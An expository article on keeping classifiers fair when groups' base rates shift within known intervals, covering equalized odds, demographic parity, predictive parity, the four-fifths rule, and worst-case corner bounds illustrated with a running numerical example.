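# Fair classification when base rates may shift within a known interval

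## Group fairness and changing base rates

Group fairness is a family of statistical requirements on automated decisions. Under each requirement, some rate, such as the share of loan applicants a model approves or the share of sick patients it flags, must be equal or nearly equal across races, sexes, age bands or other social groups. Developers usually check these requirements on historical data and then use the model on different people, often years later, so the check is reliable only to the extent that the two populations are similar.

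*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) opens with the example of a hospital that trains a disease-risk model on data from 2019 and tunes it until its error rates match across demographic groups. By 2023, an environmental change has made the disease much more common in one group, while its frequency in the other has not changed. Whether the hospital should still expect its fairness guarantee to hold depends on the guarantee. Equal error rates will persist provided the disease still looks the same within each group as it did in 2019, but equal rates of flagging generally will not.

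Something similar happens in real data. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) applied income classifiers trained on 2014 US census data for individual states to data from 2018. Accuracy could fall while the gap between groups' acceptance rates grew. More than base rates will have changed over those four years, so this is evidence that fairness can decay, but not that base rates alone were responsible.

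### Rates and fairness criteria

Each person has features X (test results, income, repayment history), a true label Y and a group A. The label is 1 for a positive case, such as a patient who has the disease or a borrower who will repay, and 0 for a negative one. A classifier h uses the features, and sometimes the group, to make a decision Ŷ. Ŷ = 1 means that it accepts the person, which in the hospital means flagging them for follow-up. Most classifiers compute a score and accept everyone above a threshold, which may differ between groups.

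The base rate of group a is the share of its members whose true label is positive:

π_a = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

Two further rates describe how the classifier treats positives and negatives within the group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives whom it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives whom it accepts:

TPR_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

FPR_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

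Everyone whom the classifier accepts is either a positive or a negative, so the acceptance rate of the whole group is an average of these two rates, with the base rate supplying the weights:

AR_a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = π_a·TPR_a + (1 − π_a)·FPR_a

The rate difference J_a = TPR_a − FPR_a measures how much more often the classifier accepts positives than negatives. A perfect classifier has J_a = 1, and one that ignores every relevant feature has J_a = 0. Rearranging the acceptance-rate formula gives AR_a = FPR_a + π_a·J_a, which is linear in the base rate π_a with slope J_a.

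*Demographic parity* requires equal acceptance rates:

AR_0 = AR_1

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, note two long-standing criticisms of demographic parity. A model can satisfy it by accepting members of the disadvantaged group at random, and the requirement is contentious when base rates actually differ between groups.

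*Equalized odds* answers the first complaint by bringing in the true label. It requires that positives fare equally well in both groups and that negatives do too:

TPR_0 = TPR_1 and FPR_0 = FPR_1

Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that keeps only the condition on TPR. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that both criteria assume the recorded labels are correct. If a hospital has systematically missed the disease in one group, the TPR it calculates for that group leaves out the patients it missed.

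*Predictive parity* looks at the matter from the side of the decision. Among the people whom the classifier accepts, the share who are truly positive (the positive predictive value, or PPV) must be the same in each group. By Bayes' rule,

PPV_a = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = π_a·TPR_a / (π_a·TPR_a + (1 − π_a)·FPR_a)

and predictive parity requires PPV_0 = PPV_1. The denominator is just the acceptance rate.

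These criteria conflict even when base rates do not shift. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, and therefore the same J, their acceptance rates differ by J·(π_0 − π_1). A classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if the base rates are equal or J is zero, in which case the classifier does no better than chance.

Finite data can't be expected to satisfy a fairness criterion exactly, so in practice each criterion has a tolerance ε. For demographic parity between two groups, the condition becomes |AR_0 − AR_1| ≤ ε, where the left-hand side is the fairness gap. With more than two groups, Asiaee and Aryan take the largest gap between any pair, while Chen and colleagues sum the gaps over all ordered pairs. The sum counts each pair twice, so a difference of 0.05 between two groups is a violation of 0.05 under the first convention and 0.10 under the second. Comparing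 values of ε between papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment practice has long used a ratio instead of a difference. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), sets out the "four-fifths rule" in its guidelines on employee selection, which date from 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate. In the notation above, the rule of thumb is

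(lowest AR) / (highest AR) ≥ 0.8

If an employer selects 35% of applicants from one group and 28% from another, the ratio is 0.8 and the process just passes the four-fifths rule. Acceptance rates of 5% and 4% have the same ratio as rates of 90% and 72%, but the first pair differs by one percentage point and the second by eighteen. No single bound ε on the difference reproduces the four-fifths rule, because the largest difference the rule allows is a fifth of the highest acceptance rate.

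The test is not strict either. Under the guidelines, a smaller disparity may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Using this evidence is statistically sensible as long as acceptance rates are comparable across years and places, but they may not be if base rates shift.

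The rule's official standing is now uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines embody an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The statute's provisions on disparate impact (when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group) would remain, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce them.

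### Three ways a population can change

A population is a joint distribution of group, label and features. One can build it up in stages: first the groups' shares of the population, then the base rate in each group, then the features of positives and negatives in each group. In symbols,

P(X, Y, A) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | Y, A)

One can also factor the joint distribution with features before labels, as P(A) · P(X | A) · P(Y | X, A). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

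| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift within groups | Base rates, P(Y \| A) | Features given label and group, P(X \| Y, A) | A disease spreads in one group, with the same symptoms as before |
| Group-proportion shift | The groups' shares, P(A) | Everything within each group, P(X, Y \| A) | Women become a larger share of applicants |
| Covariate shift | Features, P(X \| A) | Label given features and group, P(Y \| X, A) | Incomes rise, but people on a given income repay as often as before |

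Papers use different names for these shifts. Asiaee and Aryan call label shift within groups "group-conditional prior probability shift". Barrainkua and colleagues call it label shift and use "demographic shift" for a change in group proportions. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, list a "dependence shift", one form of which is a change in P(Y | A) while the groups' shares stay fixed. This covers changes in base rates but does not require the distribution of features given label and group, P(X | Y, A), to stay fixed, an assumption that most of the mathematics needs.

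The base rates to monitor for label shift are those within each group, because fairness criteria compare groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 25% and 30%, so that 27.5% of the whole population is positive. If the rates move to 35% and 20%, the overall rate is still 27.5%, and someone monitoring only that figure would miss the change. The overall rate can also change when neither group's base rate does. If the second group grows to four-fifths of the population while the base rates stay at 25% and 30%, the overall rate rises to 29%.

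Covariate shift is harder to distinguish from label shift within groups because it usually changes the base rates too. Suppose half the applicants in one group have high incomes, 90% of high-income and 50% of low-income applicants repay, and the lender accepts only those with high incomes. The base rate is 0.70, the TPR about 0.64 and the FPR about 0.17. If the high-income share rises to 70% while repayment at each income level stays the same, the base rate rises to 0.78, the TPR to about 0.81 and the FPR to about 0.32. Under label shift within groups, the same increase in the base rate would have left the TPR and FPR unchanged. The lender cannot tell from repayment figures alone which shift has happened.

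Asiaee and Aryan regard label shift within groups as most plausible when the cause is a change in baseline risk or exposure rather than a change in how features relate to outcomes. The assumption fits the hospital reasonably well, since the disease produces the symptoms, but it fits a lender less obviously. Barrainkua and colleagues hold that most shifts in real settings combine several kinds, so label shift within groups, though a convenient assumption, has to be defended case by case.

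### The design problem

Shao and colleagues formulate ordinary fair training as minimising the expected loss subject to a fairness gap of at most ε. Both quantities are computed on the source data, in the hope that the classifier will also do well elsewhere. A designer who expects the base rates to shift needs a stronger requirement than low loss and a small fairness gap on the source data.

Write π = (π_0, π_1) for the pair of base rates at deployment, and suppose each lies in an interval, from l_a to u_a. The uncertainty set U contains every pair that the intervals allow:

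U = [l_0, u_0] × [l_1, u_1]

Let L(h) be the loss of classifier h and gap(h, π) its fairness gap when the base rates are π. The problem is then to

choose h to minimise L(h), subject to gap(h, π) ≤ ε for every π in U.

A single classifier h must meet the constraint for every π in U, since no one will be available to switch classifiers once the true rates are known. Equivalently, the worst-case fairness gap, which is the largest value of gap(h, π) over all π in U, must not exceed ε.

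This is a special case of the framework of Chen and colleagues. They call a policy ε-fair on a distribution if its disparity there is at most ε, allow each group's distribution to move by no more than a fixed amount, and take the supremum of the disparity over all distributions within that limit. If the only movement is label shift within groups, measured by the absolute change in the base rate, their condition gives an interval centred on each group's training rate. They describe the new distribution as adversarially drawn, though there need not be an actual adversary. Considering the worst case spares the designer from modelling how economies or epidemics evolve, but U may then include combinations of base rates that would hardly ever occur. For example, a recession tends to lower repayment in every group at once, but a rectangular U also includes the case where repayment falls sharply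 in one group and rises sharply in the other.

The loss needs some care as well, because it depends on the base rates too. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, then

L(h, π) = Σ_a P(A = a) · [π_a·(1 − TPR_a) + (1 − π_a)·FPR_a]

A designer can evaluate this at the training rates or guard against the worst case here too. A minimax classifier minimizes the largest loss over U. A minimax regret classifier minimizes the largest regret over U, where regret is the classifier's loss at π minus the loss of the best classifier for that π. This way, a classifier is not penalized merely because some conditions are hard for every classifier.

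### What the designer knows about the new rates

How much of this machinery is needed depends on what the designer knows at deployment. Sometimes the designer knows the new base rates exactly or almost exactly, for example from a disease registry that reports prevalence by group. The set U then shrinks to a single point, and the designer can adjust the classifier to those rates.

Often the designer has only a range for the base rates. The designer may have past fluctuations, an expert's forecast, or figures from comparable hospitals, but no data from the place and time of deployment. The interval formulation is meant for this case.

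In the intermediate case, new people have started to arrive but their outcomes are not yet known. A lender, for example, has this month's applications but will not learn for years who defaults. If label shift holds within groups, the features of these people carry information about the new base rates, since a group with more positives will show more of the features typical of positives. Asiaee and Aryan's method uses this kind of data, and it requires each new person's group membership as well as their features. Barrainkua and colleagues observe that the sensitive attribute is sometimes missing from the deployment data, which makes it harder to estimate a separate rate for each group. An estimate from a finite sample also has a margin of error, so a cautious designer who starts with unlabelled data may still end up with an interval, though probably a narrower one.

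### A running example

A small example with two groups makes the later calculations concrete. At the training base rates the classifier has the following properties.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rate difference J | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Base rate at training | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate at training | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Possible base rates at deployment | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

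The formula above gives acceptance rates of 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35 for group 0 and 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.35 for group 1, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly on its training data. It does not satisfy equalized odds, because the TPRs differ by 0.10, and it narrowly fails predictive parity, with a PPV of about 0.57 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1. At deployment, each base rate may independently rise or fall by up to 0.10, while the TPRs and FPRs stay the same.

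## Relying on criteria that do not depend on base rates

A designer who expects base rates to shift can choose a fairness criterion that does not depend on them. Equalized odds and equal opportunity both qualify because they compare only TPRs and FPRs, which do not change under label shift within groups. A classifier that satisfies either criterion on its training data will still satisfy it however far the base rates move, so the designer does not need to know the interval, forecast the shift or collect data from the new population.

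There is also a moral argument for this choice, since equal error rates are just as sensible a demand after base rates shift as before. Suppose the disease in the hospital example becomes twice as common in one group. More people in that group now need follow-up, and a classifier with fixed error rates will flag more of them. The two groups' flagging rates will diverge, but the hospital has little reason to equalize them, because doing so would mean missing more sick patients in one group or flagging more healthy people in the other.

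### Why the error rates do not move

Write P for the training population and Q for the population at deployment. Under label shift within groups, for each label y and each group a,

Q(X | Y = y, A = a) = P(X | Y = y, A = a)

The classifier computes a score f(X, a) from a person's features X and group a. For any set B of possible scores, a person in group a has a score in B exactly when their features lie in the set of values that f maps into B. Among people in group a with label y, P and Q give that set of feature values the same probability. Within group a, the scores of positives therefore have the same distribution in both populations, and so do the scores of negatives.

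Now let B be all scores at or above a threshold t. Among positives, the probability of a score in B is the TPR, and among negatives it is the FPR. Hence, for every threshold,

TPR_a(t) under Q = TPR_a(t) under P

FPR_a(t) under Q = FPR_a(t) under P

The ROC curve, which plots a group's TPR against its FPR as the threshold varies, stays where it was. The last step is to write down the equalized-odds gap, which Asiaee and Aryan measure as

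|TPR_0 − TPR_1| + |FPR_0 − FPR_1|

All four numbers are the same under P and Q, so the gap is too. No base rate appears anywhere in the argument, and the result holds for every pair of base rates strictly between 0 and 1. (At a base rate of exactly 0 a group has no positives, and its TPR is undefined.)

In 2022, Chen and colleagues noted the result in one sentence before turning to demographic parity, which does change under label shift. Their argument is slightly more general than the proof above. It requires only that, once the features and group are known, the classifier's decision depends on nothing else related to the true label, so it also covers classifiers that make some decisions at random. In February 2026, Asiaee and Aryan stated the result as a theorem and proved it by the steps given here. They add that any other criterion built only from P(Ŷ | Y, A) has the same guarantee, and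 that the guarantee still holds if the groups' shares of the population change at the same time.

Chen and colleagues' reasoning does not guarantee fixed error rates for decisions that use information outside X. If a loan officer interviews applicants and sometimes overrides the classifier, the error rates of the whole process stay fixed only if what the officer learns in interviews is also stable within each label and group.

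If a criterion does not depend on base rates, a shift in them will not fix a violation any more than it will cause one. In the running example, the TPR difference of 0.10 remains at every pair of base rates in the rectangle. A designer who wants to rely on equalized odds has to achieve it in training first.

### Experiments with imposed shifts

Asiaee and Aryan checked the theorem on synthetic data. They gave each person two features, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depended on the person's group and label. The two groups' base rates were 30% and 50% in training. At deployment they varied the rates from 10% and 70% to 70% and 10%, without changing the normal distributions. The equalized-odds gap was about 0.03 at every level of shift, while the demographic-parity gap rose from near zero when the base rates matched to over 0.2 at the largest shift.

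This result is expected from the algebra, since the experimenters held the feature distributions fixed. The test is a useful check that sampling noise does not obscure the result, but it provides no evidence that real populations shift in this way.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, ran a similar test on existing datasets. They compared two versions of a model that differed in their representations, the internal summaries of people from which the model computes scores. In one version, representations had the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, which implies equalized odds; in the other, they had the same distribution across the groups as a whole, which implies demographic parity. The researchers trained both versions on data with equal base rates, then made the rates diverge by deleting up to three-quarters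 of the positives in the group with the lower rate.

| | Gap at equal base rates | Gap at the largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned within each label: equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Aligned within each label: demographic parity | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Aligned across whole groups: demographic parity | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The features are real, but the shift is again artificial. Deleting positives at random leaves the remaining positives with the same features on average, so the stability assumption held by construction. The last row shows that even the model trained for demographic parity no longer satisfied it after the shift, so training for that criterion at one set of base rates did not ensure it at another.

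### Retuning the thresholds

The theorem applies to a fixed decision rule, but organisations rarely keep a rule fixed for long. They retrain on recent data or move the thresholds once they notice that the population has changed, and either step can break equalized odds.

In one example from Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic data, the two groups' base rates changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The unadjusted classifier had an equalized-odds gap of 0.029 and a demographic-parity gap of 0.106. Resetting each group's threshold to equalize acceptance rates cut the demographic-parity gap to 0.020, but it raised the equalized-odds gap to about 0.15 and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to about 81%.

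In that case somebody deliberately pursued a different criterion, but retuning for accuracy alone can do the same damage. Suppose that in both groups the scores of negatives are normally distributed around 0 and those of positives around 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and that both base rates are 50%. The threshold that minimises errors is 1, halfway between the two means, and it gives a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16 in each group, so equalized odds holds exactly.

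If the base rate in one group then rises to 70%, a person in that group with a given score is more likely to be positive than before, and the error-minimising threshold for the group drops to about 0.58. The group's TPR rises to 0.92 and its FPR to 0.28. A developer makes this change by updating the model's probabilities for the new base rates and continuing to accept everyone more likely than not to be positive. Negatives in that group are now almost twice as likely to be accepted as negatives in the other group, although nobody intended to treat them differently.

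A defender of equalized odds can reasonably reply that the designer may retune the thresholds, provided the new ones still satisfy the criterion. The base-rate shift does not change the ROC curves, so every pair of thresholds that gave equal TPRs and FPRs on the training data still does. In the example, any threshold shared by the two groups satisfies equalized odds. If the groups are the same size, the best shared threshold after the shift is about 0.80, and the overall error rates compare as follows.

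| Thresholds after the shift | Equalized odds | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Left at 1 in both groups | Holds | 15.9% |
| Best shared threshold, 0.80 | Holds | 15.4% |
| Best separate thresholds, 1 and 0.58 | Broken | 14.9% |

So the designer can get about half of the possible improvement without giving up the guarantee. Real groups usually have different score distributions, and then there may be few or no pairs of thresholds at which both the TPRs and the FPRs agree. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, so with continuous scores each group has a threshold for every level of TPR, which gives a curve of acceptable pairs to search. Finding the best pair requires the new base rates, but an error in estimating them reduces accuracy without affecting the fairness guarantee.

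### Overall error still depends on base rates

Fixed TPRs and FPRs do not mean a fixed number of mistakes. By the loss formula given earlier, the share of wrong decisions in group a is

FPR_a + π_a·(1 − TPR_a − FPR_a)

which is linear in the base rate. Consider a cautious classifier that accepts 60% of positives and only 5% of negatives in both groups. While both base rates are 10%, it satisfies equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity together. Then the base rate in group 1 rises to 40%.

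| After the shift | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of wrong decisions | 0.085 | 0.19 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.105 | 0.27 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.57 | 0.89 |

People in group 1 are now more than twice as likely as people in group 0 to receive a wrong decision, even though the classifier still satisfies equalized odds. Defenders of the criterion can answer that the classifier's error rates for positives and negatives have not changed. Group 1 simply has a higher share of positives, and the classifier misses 40% of them. That seems right, but it may matter little to a patient whose disease goes undetected. A designer who cares about the total number of errors still has to consider how the base rates might shift.

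### Small groups

The theorem concerns the true TPR and FPR, but the designer has only estimates. The error in an estimated TPR shrinks with the square root of the number of positives in the sample, so halving it takes four times as many positives. A small group with a low base rate may have very few. For example, a sample of 500 people from a group with a base rate of 10% has about 50 positives. If the true TPR is 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.11, so the designer could measure identical TPRs in two groups whose true TPRs differ by 0.10.

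Parikh and colleagues found that aligning representations within each label reduced the equalized-odds gap on every dataset in their main comparison except Communities and Crime, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.28. They point out that one group in that dataset had fewer than 80 rows in the relevant stratum.

Monitoring after deployment is harder still. A lender can compute acceptance rates as soon as it makes its decisions, but computing a TPR requires true labels. The lender waits years to learn whether the applicants it accepted repay, and it never learns whether those it rejected would have repaid. If the stability assumption is wrong and the error rates shift, the lender may be slow to find out.

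The same assumption helps with estimation, though. If features keep their distribution within each label and group, the designer can estimate a group's TPR by pooling its positives from different years or hospitals, even where the base rates differed widely. A hospital can also recruit extra patients already known to have the disease, as long as they are typical of patients with it. Neither approach works in general for acceptance rates, which depend on how common the disease was when and where the data were collected.

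### When another criterion matters

The table above also illustrates why a designer cannot simply adopt equalized odds and expect the other criteria to follow. Rearranging the formula for the positive predictive value gives

PPV_a / (1 − PPV_a) = [π_a / (1 − π_a)] · [TPR_a / FPR_a]

In words, the odds that an accepted person is truly positive equal the odds for the group as a whole, multiplied by the ratio of TPR to FPR. Under equalized odds that ratio is the same in both groups (12 in the table), so their predictive values can be equal only if their base rates are equal. The main exception is a classifier with an FPR of zero, which never accepts a negative and so has a predictive value of 1 in every group. Equalized odds and demographic parity also conflict, as the previous section showed.

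Asiaee and Aryan credit the general impossibility results to two 2017 papers, one by Alexandra Chouldechova and one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. The second concerns risk scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. When a score is calibrated within groups, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other score. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated within groups cannot have both the same average for positives in every group and the same average for negatives in every group.

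These results describe a single population, but they matter more when base rates drift. If the groups start with equal base rates, one classifier can meet every criterion, so the designer may never notice the conflict. Once the rates diverge, the designer has to give up at least one criterion, and keeping the classifier unchanged amounts to choosing equalized odds.

Reducing the equalized-odds gap can greatly widen the gap in predictive value. Parikh and colleagues removed half the positives from the lower-rate group in Adult, a standard dataset of US incomes. Compared with an ordinary model, the version aligned within each label reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.08 but increased the gap in predictive value from 0.18 to 0.40. They also warn of "leveling down", where a method achieves equality by making the classifier worse for the group it served best. For example, if patients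 in one group tend to have more severe disease, their disease is easier to detect, and equal TPRs may require the classifier to miss some cases it could have caught.

Defenders of these criteria can reduce the conflict with calibration. As Parikh and colleagues acknowledge, decisions made by applying thresholds to calibrated scores can still have equal error rates across groups. The stronger requirement that the whole distribution of scores match across groups within each label generally rules out calibration. A hospital could therefore show doctors a calibrated risk for each patient and choose flagging thresholds that equalize error rates. The flag alone would still mean different things in different groups (57% against 89% in the table), but a doctor who also sees the score would not be misled.

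Asiaee and Aryan call the choice of criterion a normative decision that their technical results do not resolve. Robustness is at most a reason to prefer equalized odds among criteria that are already morally acceptable, since a classifier that accepts everybody is also perfectly robust. The choice depends largely on whether a change in base rates ought to change acceptance rates. It plainly should when the classifier tests for a disease, but this is less clear for loans. If one group loses more jobs than another in a recession, fewer of its members will be able to repay, and a lender with fixed error rates will approve fewer of them. Someone who thinks lenders should not pass the shock on in this way has a reason to want demographic parity, even though it is less convenient mathematically.

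The law also determines the criterion for some users. If the classifier in the table selected job applicants, the ratio of acceptance rates would be about 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold, despite identical error rates in the two groups. US federal enforcement of disparate-impact standards has receded. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) notes that an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such claims lower priority. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, effective July 21, 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. But that liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), so a lender with stable error rates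 may still have to defend acceptance rates that change.

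## Bounding the worst unfairness of a fixed classifier

Some organisations can't rely on equalized odds because they are judged on acceptance rates under a law or policy. They can work out before deployment how far apart the groups' acceptance rates could drift. Under label shift within groups, each group's TPR and FPR stay fixed, so the calculation needs only these rates and an interval for each group's base rate. It requires no retraining or data from the new population.

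### The worst corner

A group's acceptance rate, FPR_a + π_a·J_a, is linear in its base rate π_a, with slope J_a. The slope is steeper when the classifier separates positives from negatives better. In the running example, a rise of 10 percentage points in the base rate raises the acceptance rate by 6 points in group 0 and 5 points in group 1.

For two groups, the signed difference in acceptance rates is

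D = AR_0 − AR_1 = (FPR_0 − FPR_1) + π_0·J_0 − π_1·J_1

If both slopes are positive, D rises with π_0 and falls as π_1 rises. Over the rectangle U, D is therefore largest at the corner (u_0, l_1) and smallest at (l_0, u_1). The fairness gap is the absolute value of D, so it reaches its maximum at one of these two corners.

Now write c_a for the centre of group a's interval and w_a for half its width. Going from the centre to either of these corners moves the two acceptance rates in opposite directions, by w_0·J_0 and w_1·J_1. Hence

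worst gap = |D at the centre| + w_0·J_0 + w_1·J_1

The formula uses the absolute value of each slope. The result is the exact worst case because a pair of base rates in U attains it. In the running example, the half-widths are 0.10, and the formula gives 0 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. The full set of corners is below.

| Base rates, groups 0 and 1 | Acceptance rates | Gap | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
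| 0.25 and 0.30 (training) | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 and 0.20 | 0.41 and 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.732 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.29 and 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.725 |
| 0.35 and 0.40 | 0.41 and 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.976 |
| 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.29 and 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.967 |

A classifier with perfect parity in training can thus fall below the four-fifths threshold even if the classifier itself doesn't change. The worst ratio also lies at a corner, because AR_0/AR_1 rises with π_0 and falls as π_1 rises. Two corners share the same gap but have slightly different ratios, so a designer subject to the four-fifths rule should compute the ratio directly. This calculation also shows that the ratio stays at 0.8 or above as long as neither base rate moves more than 7 points from its training value.

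The formula starts from the gap at the centre of the intervals, which may differ from the training gap. Suppose the designer expects both base rates to rise by up to 10 percentage points and neither to fall. The intervals are then centred at 0.30 and 0.35, with half-widths of 0.05. The gap at the centres is 0.005, and the worst gap is 0.06.

With more than two groups, the designer computes each group's highest and lowest possible acceptance rates, then finds the largest difference between one group's highest rate and another group's lowest. The bound can also account for sampling error. An acceptance rate is a weighted average of TPR and FPR, so if the estimates of both are within η of their true values, each acceptance rate is also within η, and the gap is off by at most 2η. With η = 0.02, the worst gap the designer can guarantee in the running example rises from 0.11 to 0.15.

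Under exact equalized odds, the two groups share one line, so the parity gap is J·|π_0 − π_1|. Raising group 1's TPR to 0.80 would give the running example equalized odds. Its parity gap would be 0.03 in training and 0.15 in the worst case, at base rates of 0.15 and 0.40. Judged by acceptance rates, this classifier is less fair than the original in training and can also be less fair after base rates shift.

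Asiaee and Aryan derive the straight-line formula and use it to predict drift. On their synthetic data, the predictions closely matched the measured gaps. They also resampled the Adult income data to impose new base rates in each sex. An unadjusted classifier had a parity gap of 0.149 at base rates of 20% and 25%, 0.189 at 15% and 40%, and 0.216 at 8% and 45%. Divergence in base rates widened the gap, but most of the 0.149 must come from unequal error rates, because the gap at 20% and 25% could not have exceeded 0.05 if men and women had shared the same TPR and FPR.

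### More groups and other shifts

Chen and colleagues reached a similar bound four years earlier by a different route. They let each group's base rate move by at most B_g from its training value and ask how fast the largest possible disparity can grow as B_g grows. A change in one group's acceptance rate affects its gap with each of the other groups. With K groups, the disparity therefore grows at a rate of at most (K − 1)·|J_g|. Adding up this growth from no shift to the full shift gives their theorem for label shift:

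disparity at deployment ≤ disparity in training + (K − 1)·Σ_g B_g·|J_g|

For two groups, this is the corner formula with intervals centred on the training rates. The paper's definition of disparity counts every pair of groups twice, but the proof of the theorem counts each pair once, and the theorem is correct under that count. Applying the definition literally to the running example gives a worst disparity of 0.22, twice the theorem's apparent bound.

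For three or more groups, the bound is valid but loose, because the gaps cannot all widen by their maximum amounts at once. If three groups have equal acceptance rates, and each has J = 0.5 and a base rate that may move by 0.10, then each acceptance rate can rise or fall by 0.05. In the worst case, two rates move in one direction and the third moves in the other. This produces two gaps of 0.10 and one of zero, for a total of 0.20, while the theorem's bound is 0.30.

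Even with two groups, the worst case may be far from what happens. Chen and colleagues compared their bound with a simulated population in which the share of positives in each group changes with how well the classifier's decisions reward the positives. The bound agreed closely with the simulation when the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions, but overstated the change when they moved together. The table above has the same pattern, with a gap of 0.01 if both base rates rise by 10 points.

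They also prove a bound for covariate shift, where features change but their relation to the labels does not. Let ω_g be the ratio of the new to the old frequency of each set of features in group g, and β_g the group's acceptance rate in training. For two groups,

disparity at deployment ≤ disparity in training + Σ_g √(β_g·(1 − β_g)·Var(ω_g))

The change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between ω_g and the decision, so its size is at most the product of their standard deviations. For a given standard deviation of ω_g, this bound is largest when the group's acceptance rate is near 50%, because the decision's standard deviation is largest there.

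Applying the wrong theorem can greatly underestimate the change in a group's acceptance rate. Consider again the lender from the start, who accepts only high-income applicants. When the high-income share of a group rises from 50% to 70%, ω is 1.4 for high incomes and 0.6 for low ones, with a variance of 0.16. The covariate-shift formula bounds the change in the acceptance rate at √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.20, which equals the actual change. The same shift raises the base rate from 0.70 to 0.78. A lender who saw only that rise and assumed label shift would multiply 0.08 by J = 0.48 and predict a change of about 0.04, a fifth of the true one. In real census data, where neither assumption holds exactly, the label-shift bound overestimated the change between 2014 and 2018 but had the right order of magnitude.

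### Parity at two sets of base rates

Could a well-chosen classifier avoid drift altogether and keep exact demographic parity as the base rates move? Asiaee and Aryan prove that it can't, except along one particular path. Suppose a fixed classifier satisfies parity at base rates (π_0, π_1) and again at a different pair (π'_0, π'_1). Then

FPR_0 + π_0·J_0 = FPR_1 + π_1·J_1

FPR_0 + π'_0·J_0 = FPR_1 + π'_1·J_1

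Subtracting the first line from the second removes the false positive rates and leaves

J_0·(π'_0 − π_0) = J_1·(π'_1 − π_1)

If the classifier is informative in both groups, neither J is zero, and a shift preserves parity exactly when the change in group 0's base rate divided by the change in group 1's equals J_1/J_0. If both J's are zero, the classifier accepts positives and negatives at the same rate within each group, so the base rates don't affect parity. The published theorem lists only these two cases, but the equation also allows a third, in which the classifier is uninformative in just one group. That group's base rate can then change freely, while the other group's must stay the same.

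In the running example, the changes in the base rates must have a ratio of 0.5/0.6, or five to six, to preserve parity. If the base rates rise by 5 and 6 points, to 0.30 and 0.36, both acceptance rates become 0.38. The pairs of base rates that preserve parity form a line through the rectangle, and rates that change for unrelated reasons will almost never fall on it.

This is less restrictive than it sounds, because no real audit demands exact equality. With a tolerance of ε, the line widens into a strip, which covers 70% of the rectangle's area in the running example when ε = 0.05. The theorem rules out a guarantee of exact parity, but the corner formula measures how much approximate parity remains possible, which depends on the slopes and the width of the intervals.

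Asiaee and Aryan also remark informally that parity does not drift when both base rates change by the same proportion. This is true only if the groups have equal false positive rates. Suppose parity holds in training and both base rates are then multiplied by r. Each group's acceptance rate becomes r·AR − (r − 1)·FPR_a, where AR is the shared rate in training, so the new gap is

|r − 1|·|FPR_0 − FPR_1|

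The two groups in the running example have equal FPRs, so raising both base rates by 20%, to 0.30 and 0.36, kept parity. Suppose instead that group 1 had an FPR of 0.11 and a TPR of 0.91. The classifier would still accept 35% of group 1 in training, but if both base rates doubled, it would accept 50% of group 0 and 59% of group 1. A monitoring rule that ignored proportional changes would not detect this gap.

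### Predictive value

Predictive value also depends on the base rate, but along a curve. Differentiating the formula for the positive predictive value gives its slope:

change in PPV_a per unit of π_a = TPR_a·FPR_a / AR_a²

The slope is never negative, so the same two corners produce the worst gap. But the slope isn't constant, so the half-width formula no longer works and the designer has to evaluate each corner separately.

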